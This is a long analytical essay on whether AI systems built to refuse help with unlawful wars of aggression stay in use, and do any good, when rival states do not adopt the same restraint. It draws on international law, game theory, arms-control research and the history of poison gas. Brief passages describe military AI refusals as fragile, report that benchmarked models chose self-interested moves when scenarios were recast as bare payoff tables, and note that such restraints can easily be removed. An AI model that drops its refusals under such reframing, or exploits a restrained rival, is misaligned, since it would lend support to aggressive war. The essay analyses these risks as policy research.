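# Whether AI restraints on aggression require reciprocal adoption by rival states

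## What the question asks

The question is whether an AI restraint on aggression can last, and whether it does any good, if a rival state never adopts it. Such a restraint is a disposition or rule, built into a state's own AI, that makes the AI refuse to help start an unlawful war. For example, two rival states, A and B, might both use AI systems to plan military operations. State A has built its systems to refuse to plan or launch an unlawful attack on another country, though they can still help repel one. State B's systems have no such restraint and will produce an invasion plan for any officer with the authority to ask for one.

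State A is invented, but militaries do have plans to use AI in war planning. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered work on AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. By June, NOTUS was reporting in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the Pentagon was pushing to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. A refusal at the planning stage would affect work that at least one large military already wants AI to do.

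### Aggression in law

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, member states must not threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". A state using this right must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The Council can also order military action, and under Article 39 it decides whether an act of aggression has taken place.

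The UN Charter does not define aggression, but the General Assembly did so in 1974, in Resolution 3314. Article 1 of the resolution's *Definition of Aggression* defines it as a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territory or independence of another state, or in any other manner that breaches the Charter. Article 3 gives examples: invasion and any resulting occupation, however short; bombardment; a blockade of ports; an attack on another state's forces; keeping troops in a host country after its consent ends; letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression; and sending armed bands or mercenaries across a border. Article 5 rules out every political, economic or military justification.

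States were slow to agree on this text. Elizabeth Wilmshurst (2008), in *Definition of Aggression*, a note for the UN's legal library, counts four special committees between 1952 and 1974. She quotes a UN rapporteur of the early 1950s who thought that aggression by its very essence escapes definition. She adds that the Security Council had rarely if ever used the definition for its main purpose, guiding the Council's own rulings. States have since made more use of it. Pezzano, in *War in Ukraine and the Legal Validity of the Definition of Aggression*, starts from the many times they invoked it over Russia's invasion.

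The list of acts is the easy part of the definition to build into a machine, because an act such as a blockade is not hard to recognise. But under Article 2 the first use of force is only prima facie evidence of aggression (enough to establish it unless rebutted), and Article 6 leaves lawful force untouched. Bombing B's airfields is on the list, but A might lawfully do it the morning after B invades. Whether the same order is aggression or defence depends on who fired first, what the Council has authorised and whether a host government consented. These facts lie outside the order, and an operator who wants a war can feed the system a false account of them. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 51 covers a strike against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, so a designer who copies the law into a model must either settle that dispute or leave it to the model.

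### What a state could build in

The most direct form of restraint is trained refusal. If a staff officer asks for a plan to seize a neighbour's port, the system declines. Developers can also write down how a model should behave and train it on that document, as AI companies do with constitutions or model specifications. Rivals might learn something about the state's intentions from a published specification. The state can instead leave the model as it is and limit its use through contract terms, access controls or a rule that a legal officer must approve certain tasks.

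The American government has moved against limits that suppliers impose. In the January memorandum, the Secretary of War told the Department of War to use models free of usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications, and to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June, goes further and bars companies from holding the power to disable or block an AI system on which American forces depend. Neither order forbids a restraint on aggression as such, since aggression is not a lawful use. But both leave the chain of command to judge what is lawful, and State A's design takes part of that judgement away from it.

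Whether a model could make the judgement well is a separate matter. In 2025, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight language models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a paper on AI agents that obey the law even against their principals' wishes, reports that most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts and the best refused more than 98 per cent. It calls these refusals fragile, with no guarantee that they survive determined users, long exchanges or greater autonomy. The models tested are now old, but the larger weakness for present purposes is that the requests were blatant. Preparations for an invasion would reach a planning system as fuel tables, rail schedules and tide predictions, all lawful to compute, and the system would have to recognise their combined purpose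 in order to refuse. Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* lists this need for "global reasoning" as one of three obstacles to machines that follow the law, along with the variety of legal rules and shifts in the meaning of words.

### Weapons that refuse orders

The nearest existing debate is about weapons that refuse orders. Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* defines refusal as rejecting or departing from an instruction in order to stay aligned with a higher goal. A chatbot already does this when it declines to explain how to make mustard gas, and a weapon might do it if it found civilians near its target. Many people implicitly want weapons to have this capacity. Holland Michel notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons (those that select and attack targets without further human intervention) partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order.

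Two lawyers, Grimal and Pollard, make the fullest case for it in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021). They start with soldiers, whose duty to disobey varies by country. An American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while the German test is whether an order respects human dignity and serves a proper military purpose. For machines, they propose separate rules of engagement, which several independent systems would apply in stages, each making one determination. Their machine would keep checking the target and weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. It would also check whether the human giving the order was motivated by something like revenge or self-preservation, and it could reject a lawful order that rested on human error. They compare it with the anti-stall mechanism that corrects a pilot's mistake, but they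 concede in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max fleet in 2019.

Holland Michel objects that a commander whose weapon prevents him from breaking the law has not chosen to obey it, so his conduct is neither compliance nor violation but "some third thing". He grants that the practical results might look the same. For State B, that concession largely answers the objection, because B cares whether the attack comes and not whether A's generals deserve credit for its absence. The objection has more force inside A, where officers who have never had to ask whether a war is lawful will be poorly prepared to ask it when somebody switches the restraint off. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) makes the related complaint that leaders may use machine outputs as moral insulation, and argues that ethical frameworks for machines are the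 wrong remedy.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues that autonomous weapons could clash with the humanitarian spirit of the law even while complying with every rule. An article published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI explains why. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and soldiers sometimes hold fire even when they could lawfully shoot. Programming a machine to attack every lawful target it finds turns that permission into an instruction. A designer could make a similar mistake with a restraint on aggression by treating every war that the system does not refuse as one that it recommends.

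Nearly all of this concerns conduct within a war, which lawyers treat separately from the decision to start one. A missile's guidance software can perhaps detect a bus full of civilians, but not that the whole campaign is unlawful. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, picks targets and times strikes should count as a weapon system in its own right. A restraint on aggression would have to apply at a still higher level, where staffs plan campaigns. Grimal and Pollard come closest to that level when they test their scheme on an order to launch nuclear weapons.

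### Ways of adopting the restraint

State A has four ways to take the restraint on:

- alone and unconditionally, whatever B does;
- alone but conditionally, with a pledge that lasts only as long as B meets some stated test;
- by treaty with B, so that both states bind their systems;
- in a coalition of willing states that does not include B.

The conditional pledge is odder here than it would be for a weapon. If the condition is that B does not attack, the pledge adds almost nothing, because the restraint already lets A fight back. If the condition is that B builds the same restraint, and B declines, A may lawfully remove the safeguard from its software. But A gains no right to start a war, because Article 5 allows no justification for aggression. A is therefore withholding only a technical guarantee that it will meet an obligation it already has. Whether the ban on aggression binds a state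 whose enemies ignore it is a question for the law on when states may resort to force, which is separate from the laws of war.

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) set out a detailed proposal for adoption by treaty. They describe agents that obey their state except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty, so that states could guarantee the behaviour of their AI instead of merely promising it. One subject they suggest for agreement is a limit on AI agents that drive the pre-emptive use of force. They focus first on new treaties written for AI and leave older obligations, which would include the Charter, to later work. Checking that a rival's agents are bound may expose secrets the rival is unwilling to reveal, which Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge as a general obstacle to AI agreements. The scheme also assumes that an agent can reflect on a legal question and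 reach a sound decision, which *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies as a technical gap.

### Two senses of "hold"

Whether a restraint holds can mean whether State A keeps it. A crisis, a new government or a frightened general staff may give State A a reason to remove it, and the technology makes removal easy. NSPM-11 requires AI that is "steerable", which the White House defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. A state that can do this can also remove a restraint from its models. The restraint could also lapse without anyone deciding to remove it. The Department of War wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and on such a schedule State A would have to rebuild and retest the restraint with every replacement.

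The other sense is whether aggression becomes rarer. This depends only partly on A's own conduct, because the restraint might also reassure B, set an example, or tempt B to attack if it thinks A has been weakened. A restraint can last without making aggression rarer. A peaceful state could keep one for fifty years and change nothing, because it never meant to attack anyone. A more dangerous state might avoid a war by keeping its restraint for only three years, if it would otherwise have started one in that time.

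### Restraining an aim and restraining a means

Most of the restraints that states have accepted in war apply to means, either a kind of weapon or a way of using it. Examples include the restraints on gas, germ weapons and landmines, and most current rules for military AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists several of these AI rules, including the duty to review every new weapon for legality before use and the American requirement that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over force. A restraint on aggression applies to an aim, so A could keep all its weapons but could not use them for aggression.

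The difference affects what A risks. A state that gives up poison gas has none when the enemy invades, so its restraint weakens it even when it is the victim. A restraint on aggression does not weaken the victim if it works as designed. But a system that mistakes a lawful counter-attack for an unlawful first strike will refuse when the state most needs it, and B may try to cause that mistake by disguising its own attack. A restraint on aggression is also harder to verify. Inspectors can count shells and watch a stockpile burn, but they can find little evidence of a state's aim before it orders an attack, and the same planning system serves both attack and defence. The record of banned weapons is therefore better evidence on whether states keep restraints that their rivals lack than on how much a restraint on aggression would weaken them.

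Some people think reciprocity is necessary because a state that restrains its own AI while its rival does not gives up an advantage, and will drop the restraint once the danger is plain. Others think it is unnecessary because the state gives up only the ability to do what it has no right to do, and keeps all its defences. A third view is that a state needs reciprocity only where its exposure is high, meaning that it would lose heavily by restraining itself while its rival did not.

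The two American documents lean towards the first position, though neither is about aggression. NSPM-11 criticises competitors who field military AI with little regard for human oversight, and the January memorandum states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This counts against State A's rule only to the extent that the rule slows or weakens A's defence. A's exposure depends on how often its systems would wrongly refuse a defensive order and how much A would gain by striking this rival first.

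## When restraint pays: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and acting alone

How much State A risks by restraining itself depends on what State B does, and B's risk likewise depends on A. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices like these, can show this in a small table. Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. It can either restrain itself, by building AI that refuses to help start a war, or keep the option to attack. Each outcome has a payoff for each state, a number that is higher the more the state likes that outcome.

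| | B restrains itself | B keeps the option to attack |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets T |
| A keeps the option to attack | A gets T, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Game theorists use four letters for these payoffs. R (reward) is what each state gets when both restrain themselves, here 4. P (punishment) is what each gets when neither does, here 2. T (temptation) is what a state gets by exploiting a restrained rival. S (sucker's payoff) is what the restrained rival gets, initially 0 here. "Exposed payoff" is a more useful name for S, since it measures how exposed a state is when it restrains itself alone.

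With T at 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B gives up the option to attack, A gets 5 by keeping its own option and 4 by giving it up. If B keeps the option, A gets 2 by keeping its own and 0 by giving it up. A therefore does better by keeping the option whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both keep it and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by giving it up.

With T at 3, the game is a stag hunt. If A were sure that B would restrain itself, A would do the same, because it would get 4 instead of 3. If A were sure that B would not, it would keep the option and get 2 instead of 0. The two states can settle at 4 each or get stuck at 2 each. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to arms control.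 Every state likes joint disarmament best and being disarmed among armed rivals least, but all of them may arm anyway because each doubts the others.

A is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather exploit a peaceful neighbour than live beside one, and in a stag hunt if the reverse is true. Jervis argues that exploitation may be worth little, because conquered land can be expensive to garrison or hard to assimilate, and a victory may frighten other states into arming. After 1871, Bismarck wanted the other powers to help him preserve the status quo, but they distrusted him because of his earlier wars.

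### The assurance threshold

In a stag hunt, A's better choice depends on how likely B is to restrain itself. Call that probability p. If A restrains itself, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise. If it keeps the option to attack, it gets T with probability p and P otherwise. Restraint is the better choice when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

which rearranges to

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

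The left side is what A gains by matching a restrained rival instead of exploiting it, and the right side is what A loses by being restrained alone, each weighted by its probability. Solving for the point where the two sides are equal gives the assurance threshold, the lowest probability of B's restraint at which A should restrain itself:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With T at 3 and S at 0, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two-thirds, so A should restrain itself only if it thinks B is at least that likely to do the same. If S rises to 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one-third. If S rises above 2, restraint is A's better choice whatever B does, so A does not need B to reciprocate.

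The threshold also falls when the alternative to mutual restraint gets worse. If an unrestrained rivalry were worth 1 to each side instead of 2, the threshold would drop from two-thirds to one-half. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think such a race is so dangerous that states need little confidence in each other's restraint, and conclude that imperfect verification could be enough for an agreement.

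None of this helps in a prisoner's dilemma. With T at 5 and S at 0, the formula gives a threshold of 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, A should never restrain itself in a single round. Raising S to 3 does not solve the problem, because the game then becomes chicken. A would still attack a restrained B, and would restrain itself only if it thought there was at least a 50% chance that B would keep the option to attack. A good defence makes restraint safe for a state that does not want to attack anyone, but it does not make conquest less attractive to an aggressive state.

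### What a restraint on aggression does to the payoffs

An exposed payoff of 0 suits a state that has disarmed and then faces an armed enemy. State A keeps its weapons and can still use its AI in defence, so its exposed payoff should be close to P, the payoff when both states are free to attack. T should also be lower than it would be if State A had disarmed, because a state that can still defend itself is a less tempting target.

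S could even be higher than P. When both states are free to attack, each may do so out of fear that the other is about to. If B can see that A will not strike first, B loses one of its reasons to strike. But if A's restraint is secret, or B takes it for propaganda, A has given up the option of striking first without reassuring B.

A first-strike advantage lowers S further. If the side that moves first can destroy half of the other's aircraft on the ground, a state that must wait for the attack starts the war with half its aircraft. The restraint then weakens the state militarily even when it works as intended.

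An AI that mistakes defence for aggression also lowers S. Suppose a properly defended war is worth 2.5 to A, and a war in which the AI refuses to help is worth 0 (a harsh assumption, since officers can plan without the AI). If the AI wrongly refuses with probability q, then S = 2.5(1 − q). At an error rate of 10 per cent, S is 2.25 and A should keep the restraint whatever B does. At 20 per cent, S is 2, which leaves no margin. At 40 per cent, S is 1.5 and A needs to be at least one-third confident that B will keep the restraint too. A should use the error rate that B can provoke by disguising its attack, which may be far higher than the rate A measures in its own tests.

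### Offence, defence and the fear of surprise attack

Jervis writes about the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself often make another less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy large enough for that could also seize Germany's colonies and trade. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He was right about the invasion, but the Germans knew they could still lose their colonies and trade.

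In Jervis's view, the fear of being exploited, and so of a low S, drives this dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor show himself before acting because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would already be in serious danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear. If both had built the same restraint into their war planning, Austria would have taken a much larger risk.

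Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over offence and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Geography and technology affect both conditions. A restraint on aggression is meant to create the second condition with software, by making a defensive army recognisable from what its AI will refuse to do. This works only if B can check that the AI would refuse.

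Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. He described a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of the other's fear increases a small initial chance of attack. The assurance threshold shows how this might happen. Suppose A's threshold is two-thirds and it is 70 per cent confident in B's restraint. A then hears that B's generals have become nervous about A, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that they have talked B out of its restraint. A's confidence falls to 63 per cent, below its threshold, so it goes back to keeping its option to attack. When B notices, B's confidence falls too. If A's threshold were one-third, A would have kept its restraint despite the rumour.

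The threat of surprise attack can also make a low limit on missiles more dangerous than a high one. As Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The strategy of conflict*, a state that relies on retaliation needs enough missiles for some to survive the enemy's first strike. A restraint on aggression avoids this problem because it takes away no missiles. In an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) distinguished traditional disarmament from military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely, and a restraint on aggression is closer to the latter.

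If B can verify A's restraint, A can interrupt the spiral on its own. B no longer has to worry that A will attack out of fear, because A's systems will not strike first, however frightened its generals are. This is the best argument for acting alone in a stag hunt. It fails if B wanted to attack anyway, because A's restraint then reassures an aggressor that it will not be struck first.

### Repeated play

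Rivals usually meet more than once, so a state that exploits its neighbour this year faces the neighbour's response next year. Jervis observes that defecting is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but not in one repeated indefinitely. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the point famous around 1980 with computer tournaments in which programs played the game against each other many times. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

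How patient does a state have to be? Let d be the weight it puts on each round compared with the one before, so that d = 1 means it cares about the future as much as the present. Take the prisoner's dilemma with T at 5, and suppose that after one attack neither side ever restrains itself again. A state that keeps its restraint gets 4 in every round, worth 4 / (1 − d) in total. A state that attacks gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, worth 5 + 2d / (1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

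4 ≥ 5(1 − d) + 2d

or d ≥ 1/3. The general condition is d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With these payoffs, even a government that values next year at only a third of this year would keep the peace, and it would have to be just as patient against a rival playing tit for tat.

The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Suppose instead that the attack has an even chance of crippling the victim for good, after which the attacker collects 5 in every round. The required patience doubles to two-thirds. If the chance of a crippling blow reaches two in three, no amount of patience sustains restraint. Repetition is therefore a good reason to expect restraint over border incidents or cyber intrusions, which recur and leave both sides able to retaliate, but not over a war of conquest.

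The law also limits how A may retaliate. If B merely refuses to adopt the same restraint, A may drop its own but may not attack B.

### Conditional commitments

A might try to escape the prisoner's dilemma by announcing that it will restrain itself if, and only if, B does. If B believes this, it can no longer get 5. It must choose between 4 if both sides restrain themselves and 2 if neither does, so it should choose restraint. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such commitments work when the stakes are highest. A government that breaks a public promise loses some credibility, but no realistic promise can outweigh a threat to the state's survival. They have more confidence in verification, which doesn't change the payoffs but lets each side see what the other is doing.

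A can credibly threaten to drop its restraint only if it would be better off without it once B has refused, which means that S must be below P. If A's defences are good enough to put S above P, A would keep the restraint anyway, and B can work this out. Making it safer for A to restrain itself alone therefore reduces A's leverage over B.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how a conditional commitment could be made binding if computer programs chose for the players. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 2 instead of 4, so neither has a reason to change. This works even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where players cannot retaliate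 later. Tennenholtz drew on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

He also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. In the table that minimum is 2, so the programs can also support outcomes far worse than 4 for one side or both.

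The identity test requires the opponent to be "an exact copy", as *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) puts it. If two states wrote the same restraint in different words, their programs would defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this reason. They study programs that run the opponent's program to find out what it does, so that opponents that behave alike are treated alike.

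Cooper and colleagues suggest that games between programs could represent AI agents or institutions that are transparent to each other. Rival militaries are neither transparent nor bound to act through a program. To become transparent, each would have to show the other its war-planning software and prove that it was the copy in service. Even then, a modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal how the model will behave in a crisis. Generals could also plan an attack without the software. Even if the states solved these problems, the program would still defect if the other side's program did not match it, and between states that could mean starting the war that A's restraint forbids.

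Even ordinary inspection is hard for this kind of system. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe later argued that this problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it runs through a country's whole economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general has both features, so they place their hopes in monitoring superintelligence projects, which they expect to be few and easy to distinguish. An AI that helps plan military operations is more like AI in general than like one of those projects.

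### A model of pausing alone and together

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, quantifies a similar choice, though it concerns a pause in AI development, not a restraint on aggression. In his scenario, two countries are racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the leader is six months ahead. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81 per cent of the follower's early progress, but this source runs out as the gap closes. So if the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

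In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, cuts this to 29 per cent, and the same pause by both countries cuts it to 27 per cent. Reciprocity therefore adds almost nothing in the first year. It matters for longer pauses, because the leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than 12 months, while a mutual pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 per cent.

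These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends once one country reaches the goal. If the other country carries on and its programme can still cause a catastrophe, the risk is 79 per cent with the 24-month mutual pause and 94 per cent with the leader's 12-month pause.

Gan then treats the agreement as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 3.2 by advancing in secret while the other pauses, 2.5 when both pause, 1.0 when both race and 0.6 when it pauses while the other advances. Inspections can hold the agreement together. At the start of the pause, they need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, because that lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as for complying. But the supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months at the start and 5.74 months by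 the end of the second year, so deterring cheats takes more and more inspection. After month 18.9, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving their price extends this limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. They also concern a different kind of restraint, a pause in development. A country that pauses gives up some of its future strength, which is why its exposed payoff is below the payoff of racing. A state that builds a restraint on aggression can keep improving its AI and its defences, so it does not fall behind simply because time passes. But State A's restraint could also be safe in its first year and become unsafe later. If better AI made a first strike more effective, A's exposed payoff would fall even though its own software had not changed.

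### How language models choose in these games

If staffs ask AI for advice on such choices, it matters how the AI itself tends to choose. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from suitable entries in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT, basing each on one of six simple games. In one scenario, the player is a defence minister who must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, while Claude 4.5 Opus chose the limits.

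In the main test each model played against itself. The models reached the best joint outcome in 61 per cent of all scenarios, in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and in 57 per cent of the stag hunts. Models differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma, where Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash scored 18 per cent in that game but 85 per cent in the stag hunt. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores are better evidence of how much models can differ than of what any current system would do.

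A low score in the stag hunt can reflect sound choices, because the benchmark counts the safe option as a failure even when a player's confidence in its rival is below the threshold for cooperating. The effects of wording are more worrying. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested move in 91 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. A staff officer who wants hawkish advice may be able to get it by presenting the problem as a table of numbers.

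The researchers also tried changing the rules to improve the results. Adding a trusted mediator who privately advised both players helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points across six models. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points, and in games of chicken they increased the share of games that ended in a crash from 6 to 38 per cent, because models often drove straight on once it was clear that the other driver would swerve. If B's planning systems behaved this way, they might exploit A's announced restraint in a game of chicken. When the researchers paired different models in a further test, the results were 6 points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

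### When states do not know which game they are in

Critics can fairly object that this analysis assumes a state can tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, when it cannot. A can't directly observe how B's leaders value each outcome, and they have good reason to misstate it. A may not even know its own payoffs until it has fought the war.

Researchers also disagree about which game applies. Katzke and Futerman call the race for superintelligence a stag hunt (their term is "trust dilemma"), while Gan treats a pause in a similar race as a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the difference depends on how much a country values control over the technology. Gan sets this at 4, compared with 1 for survival without control, and says that neither number is based on evidence. If control is worth 2.5 instead, his formulas produce a game of chicken. At 1.5, pausing is the better choice whatever the other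 country does. The benchmark's designers found the same ambiguity when they used a model to match the MIT risks to their six games. Each risk that involved strategic interaction fitted about three games on average, although they had told the model to be inclusive.

Governments can get the game wrong in more basic ways. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did and if both did, and recommended building. It left out the case in which neither did. In the 1930s British leaders made the opposite kind of error. They understood the security dilemma well and treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances.

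One reply is that A does not need to know which game B is playing. The threshold formula contains only A's payoffs, and B's intentions affect only p, the chance that B restrains itself. If A has nothing to gain from attacking and can defend itself well enough to put S above P, then p no longer matters, and restraint is right whether B is frightened or predatory. A does need to know how well it would fight with the restraint in place, which it can partly test in exercises. On this view, how the restraint is engineered, especially its rate of false refusals, deserves more attention than B's intentions.

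A second reply applies where S is lower and p does matter. A can learn about B by breaking one large gamble into small ones. Jervis recommends this, along with inspection, because each small step shows whether the other side has cooperated, and little is lost if it has not. A can also take steps that a predatory state would lose too much by imitating. Both methods take time, which a state in a crisis may not have.

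Neither reply covers the case where A comes to prefer conquest. Jervis points out that leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors. A new government might value a neighbour's territory at 5 where the old one valued it at 3, and A would then be in a prisoner's dilemma even though B had done nothing. An AI restraint is partly an attempt to bind that later government. Whether it succeeds depends on how hard the restraint is to remove, and a lawful override would make removal easier.

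## Poison gas: from a conditional pledge to a taboo

The ban on poison gas began as a conditional commitment in 1925 and lost its conditions in 1993. Some scholars think that gas has also become taboo, meaning that states rule it out without first weighing the advantages and disadvantages each time. The ban covers only a method of fighting, so a state could comply with it while waging a war of aggression. At about the time its army was invading Poland, Germany assured Britain that it would not use gas first.

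### A promise not to go first

At the Hague Conference of 1899, delegates banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed such shells. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban would matter little. The ban applied only in wars between states that had accepted it, and it lapsed for all of them as soon as a state that had not accepted it joined the fighting. In the First World War, Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the trenches and defended this as no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

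A conference on the arms trade tried again in 1925. According to *Primary Documents*, an online collection of historical texts, the Americans wanted to stop the export of gas for use in war, France suggested banning its use, and Poland asked for bacteriological weapons to be included. The resulting Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of both in war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Geneva Protocol* notes that the treaty left states free to develop, make and store these weapons and provided no way to check compliance.

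The parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound "as between themselves". The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) explains that they were making a pledge to one another, not to the Protocol as such. A party attacked with gas could therefore reply with gas, and the pledge did not protect states that had not joined, colonies or rebel armies. Many governments stated these limits in reservations when they joined. A typical reservation bound the state "only in relation to States that have ratified it or acceded to it" and released it if an enemy broke the rules. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925* lists both conditions for the Soviet Union (joined 1928) and Britain (joined 1930). Sweden and Switzerland joined without either condition. The United States did not ratify until 1975.

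In practice this was a mutual promise not to use gas first. It was stronger than the rule of 1899 because the parties were no longer all released when a state outside the agreement joined a war. But for states such as Britain, if one enemy used gas, the promise no longer protected that enemy's allies either. Keeping the promise carried limited risk because a state could hold its own gas in reserve. If an enemy used gas first, the state would suffer that attack but could retaliate in kind.

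### The record from 1935 to 1945

Italy and Japan used gas against opponents that could not retaliate with it. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used gas in China.

After Italy used gas in Ethiopia, some people expected it to be routine in the next European war. Britain and Germany prepared for gas warfare but never used gas against each other. Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) describes several incidents that could have ended this restraint. In one, during the invasion of Poland, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas, killing and injuring several Germans. The Germans assumed, correctly, that the Polish Supreme Command had not ordered it, and they did not respond with gas, although a tit-for-tat strategy would have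 required it.

The British were just as reluctant to react. In late 1940 the War Office heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, and the British commander in the Middle East wanted to threaten retaliation. London refused because it doubted that it could or would carry out the threat, and it feared that an empty one would show Germany how worried Britain was about gas. If the Italians did use gas, Britain would not publicize it.

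By 1942 there was little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The British reservation, read literally, now released Britain from its promise to Germany, because Japan was Germany's ally. The army preferred to ignore the reports, since retaliation might bring Japanese gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. They had been alarmed in 1942 when Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Russians. They could not check whether a Soviet report of such an attack was true.

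In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. It was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. Legro estimates that about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them killed by contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the news. When they realised the secret would get out, the British and American chiefs prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did so first. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, so it was not obliged to make that promise.

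### Fear of retaliation

If fear of retaliation produced this restraint, a state's restraint depends on having a rival that is both armed and restrained. The rival matters less under other explanations.

The retaliation theory predicts that states will not use gas against enemies who have it and will be readier to use it against enemies who do not. This fits the war between Britain and Germany, as well as the wars in Ethiopia and China. The British Army's worry about India in 1942 is direct evidence that officers reasoned this way.

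Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for wars in which one side had nothing to fear and still did not use gas. Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Including Vietnam is somewhat generous, since American forces used tear gas there. Their best example is the Pacific war, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels and where Price and Tannenwald see no threat of retaliation. Japan could perhaps have retaliated against Chinese troops, but it was already gassing them. Legro notes that the Allies found it acceptable to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flame-throwers, while some considered it illegitimate to gas them.

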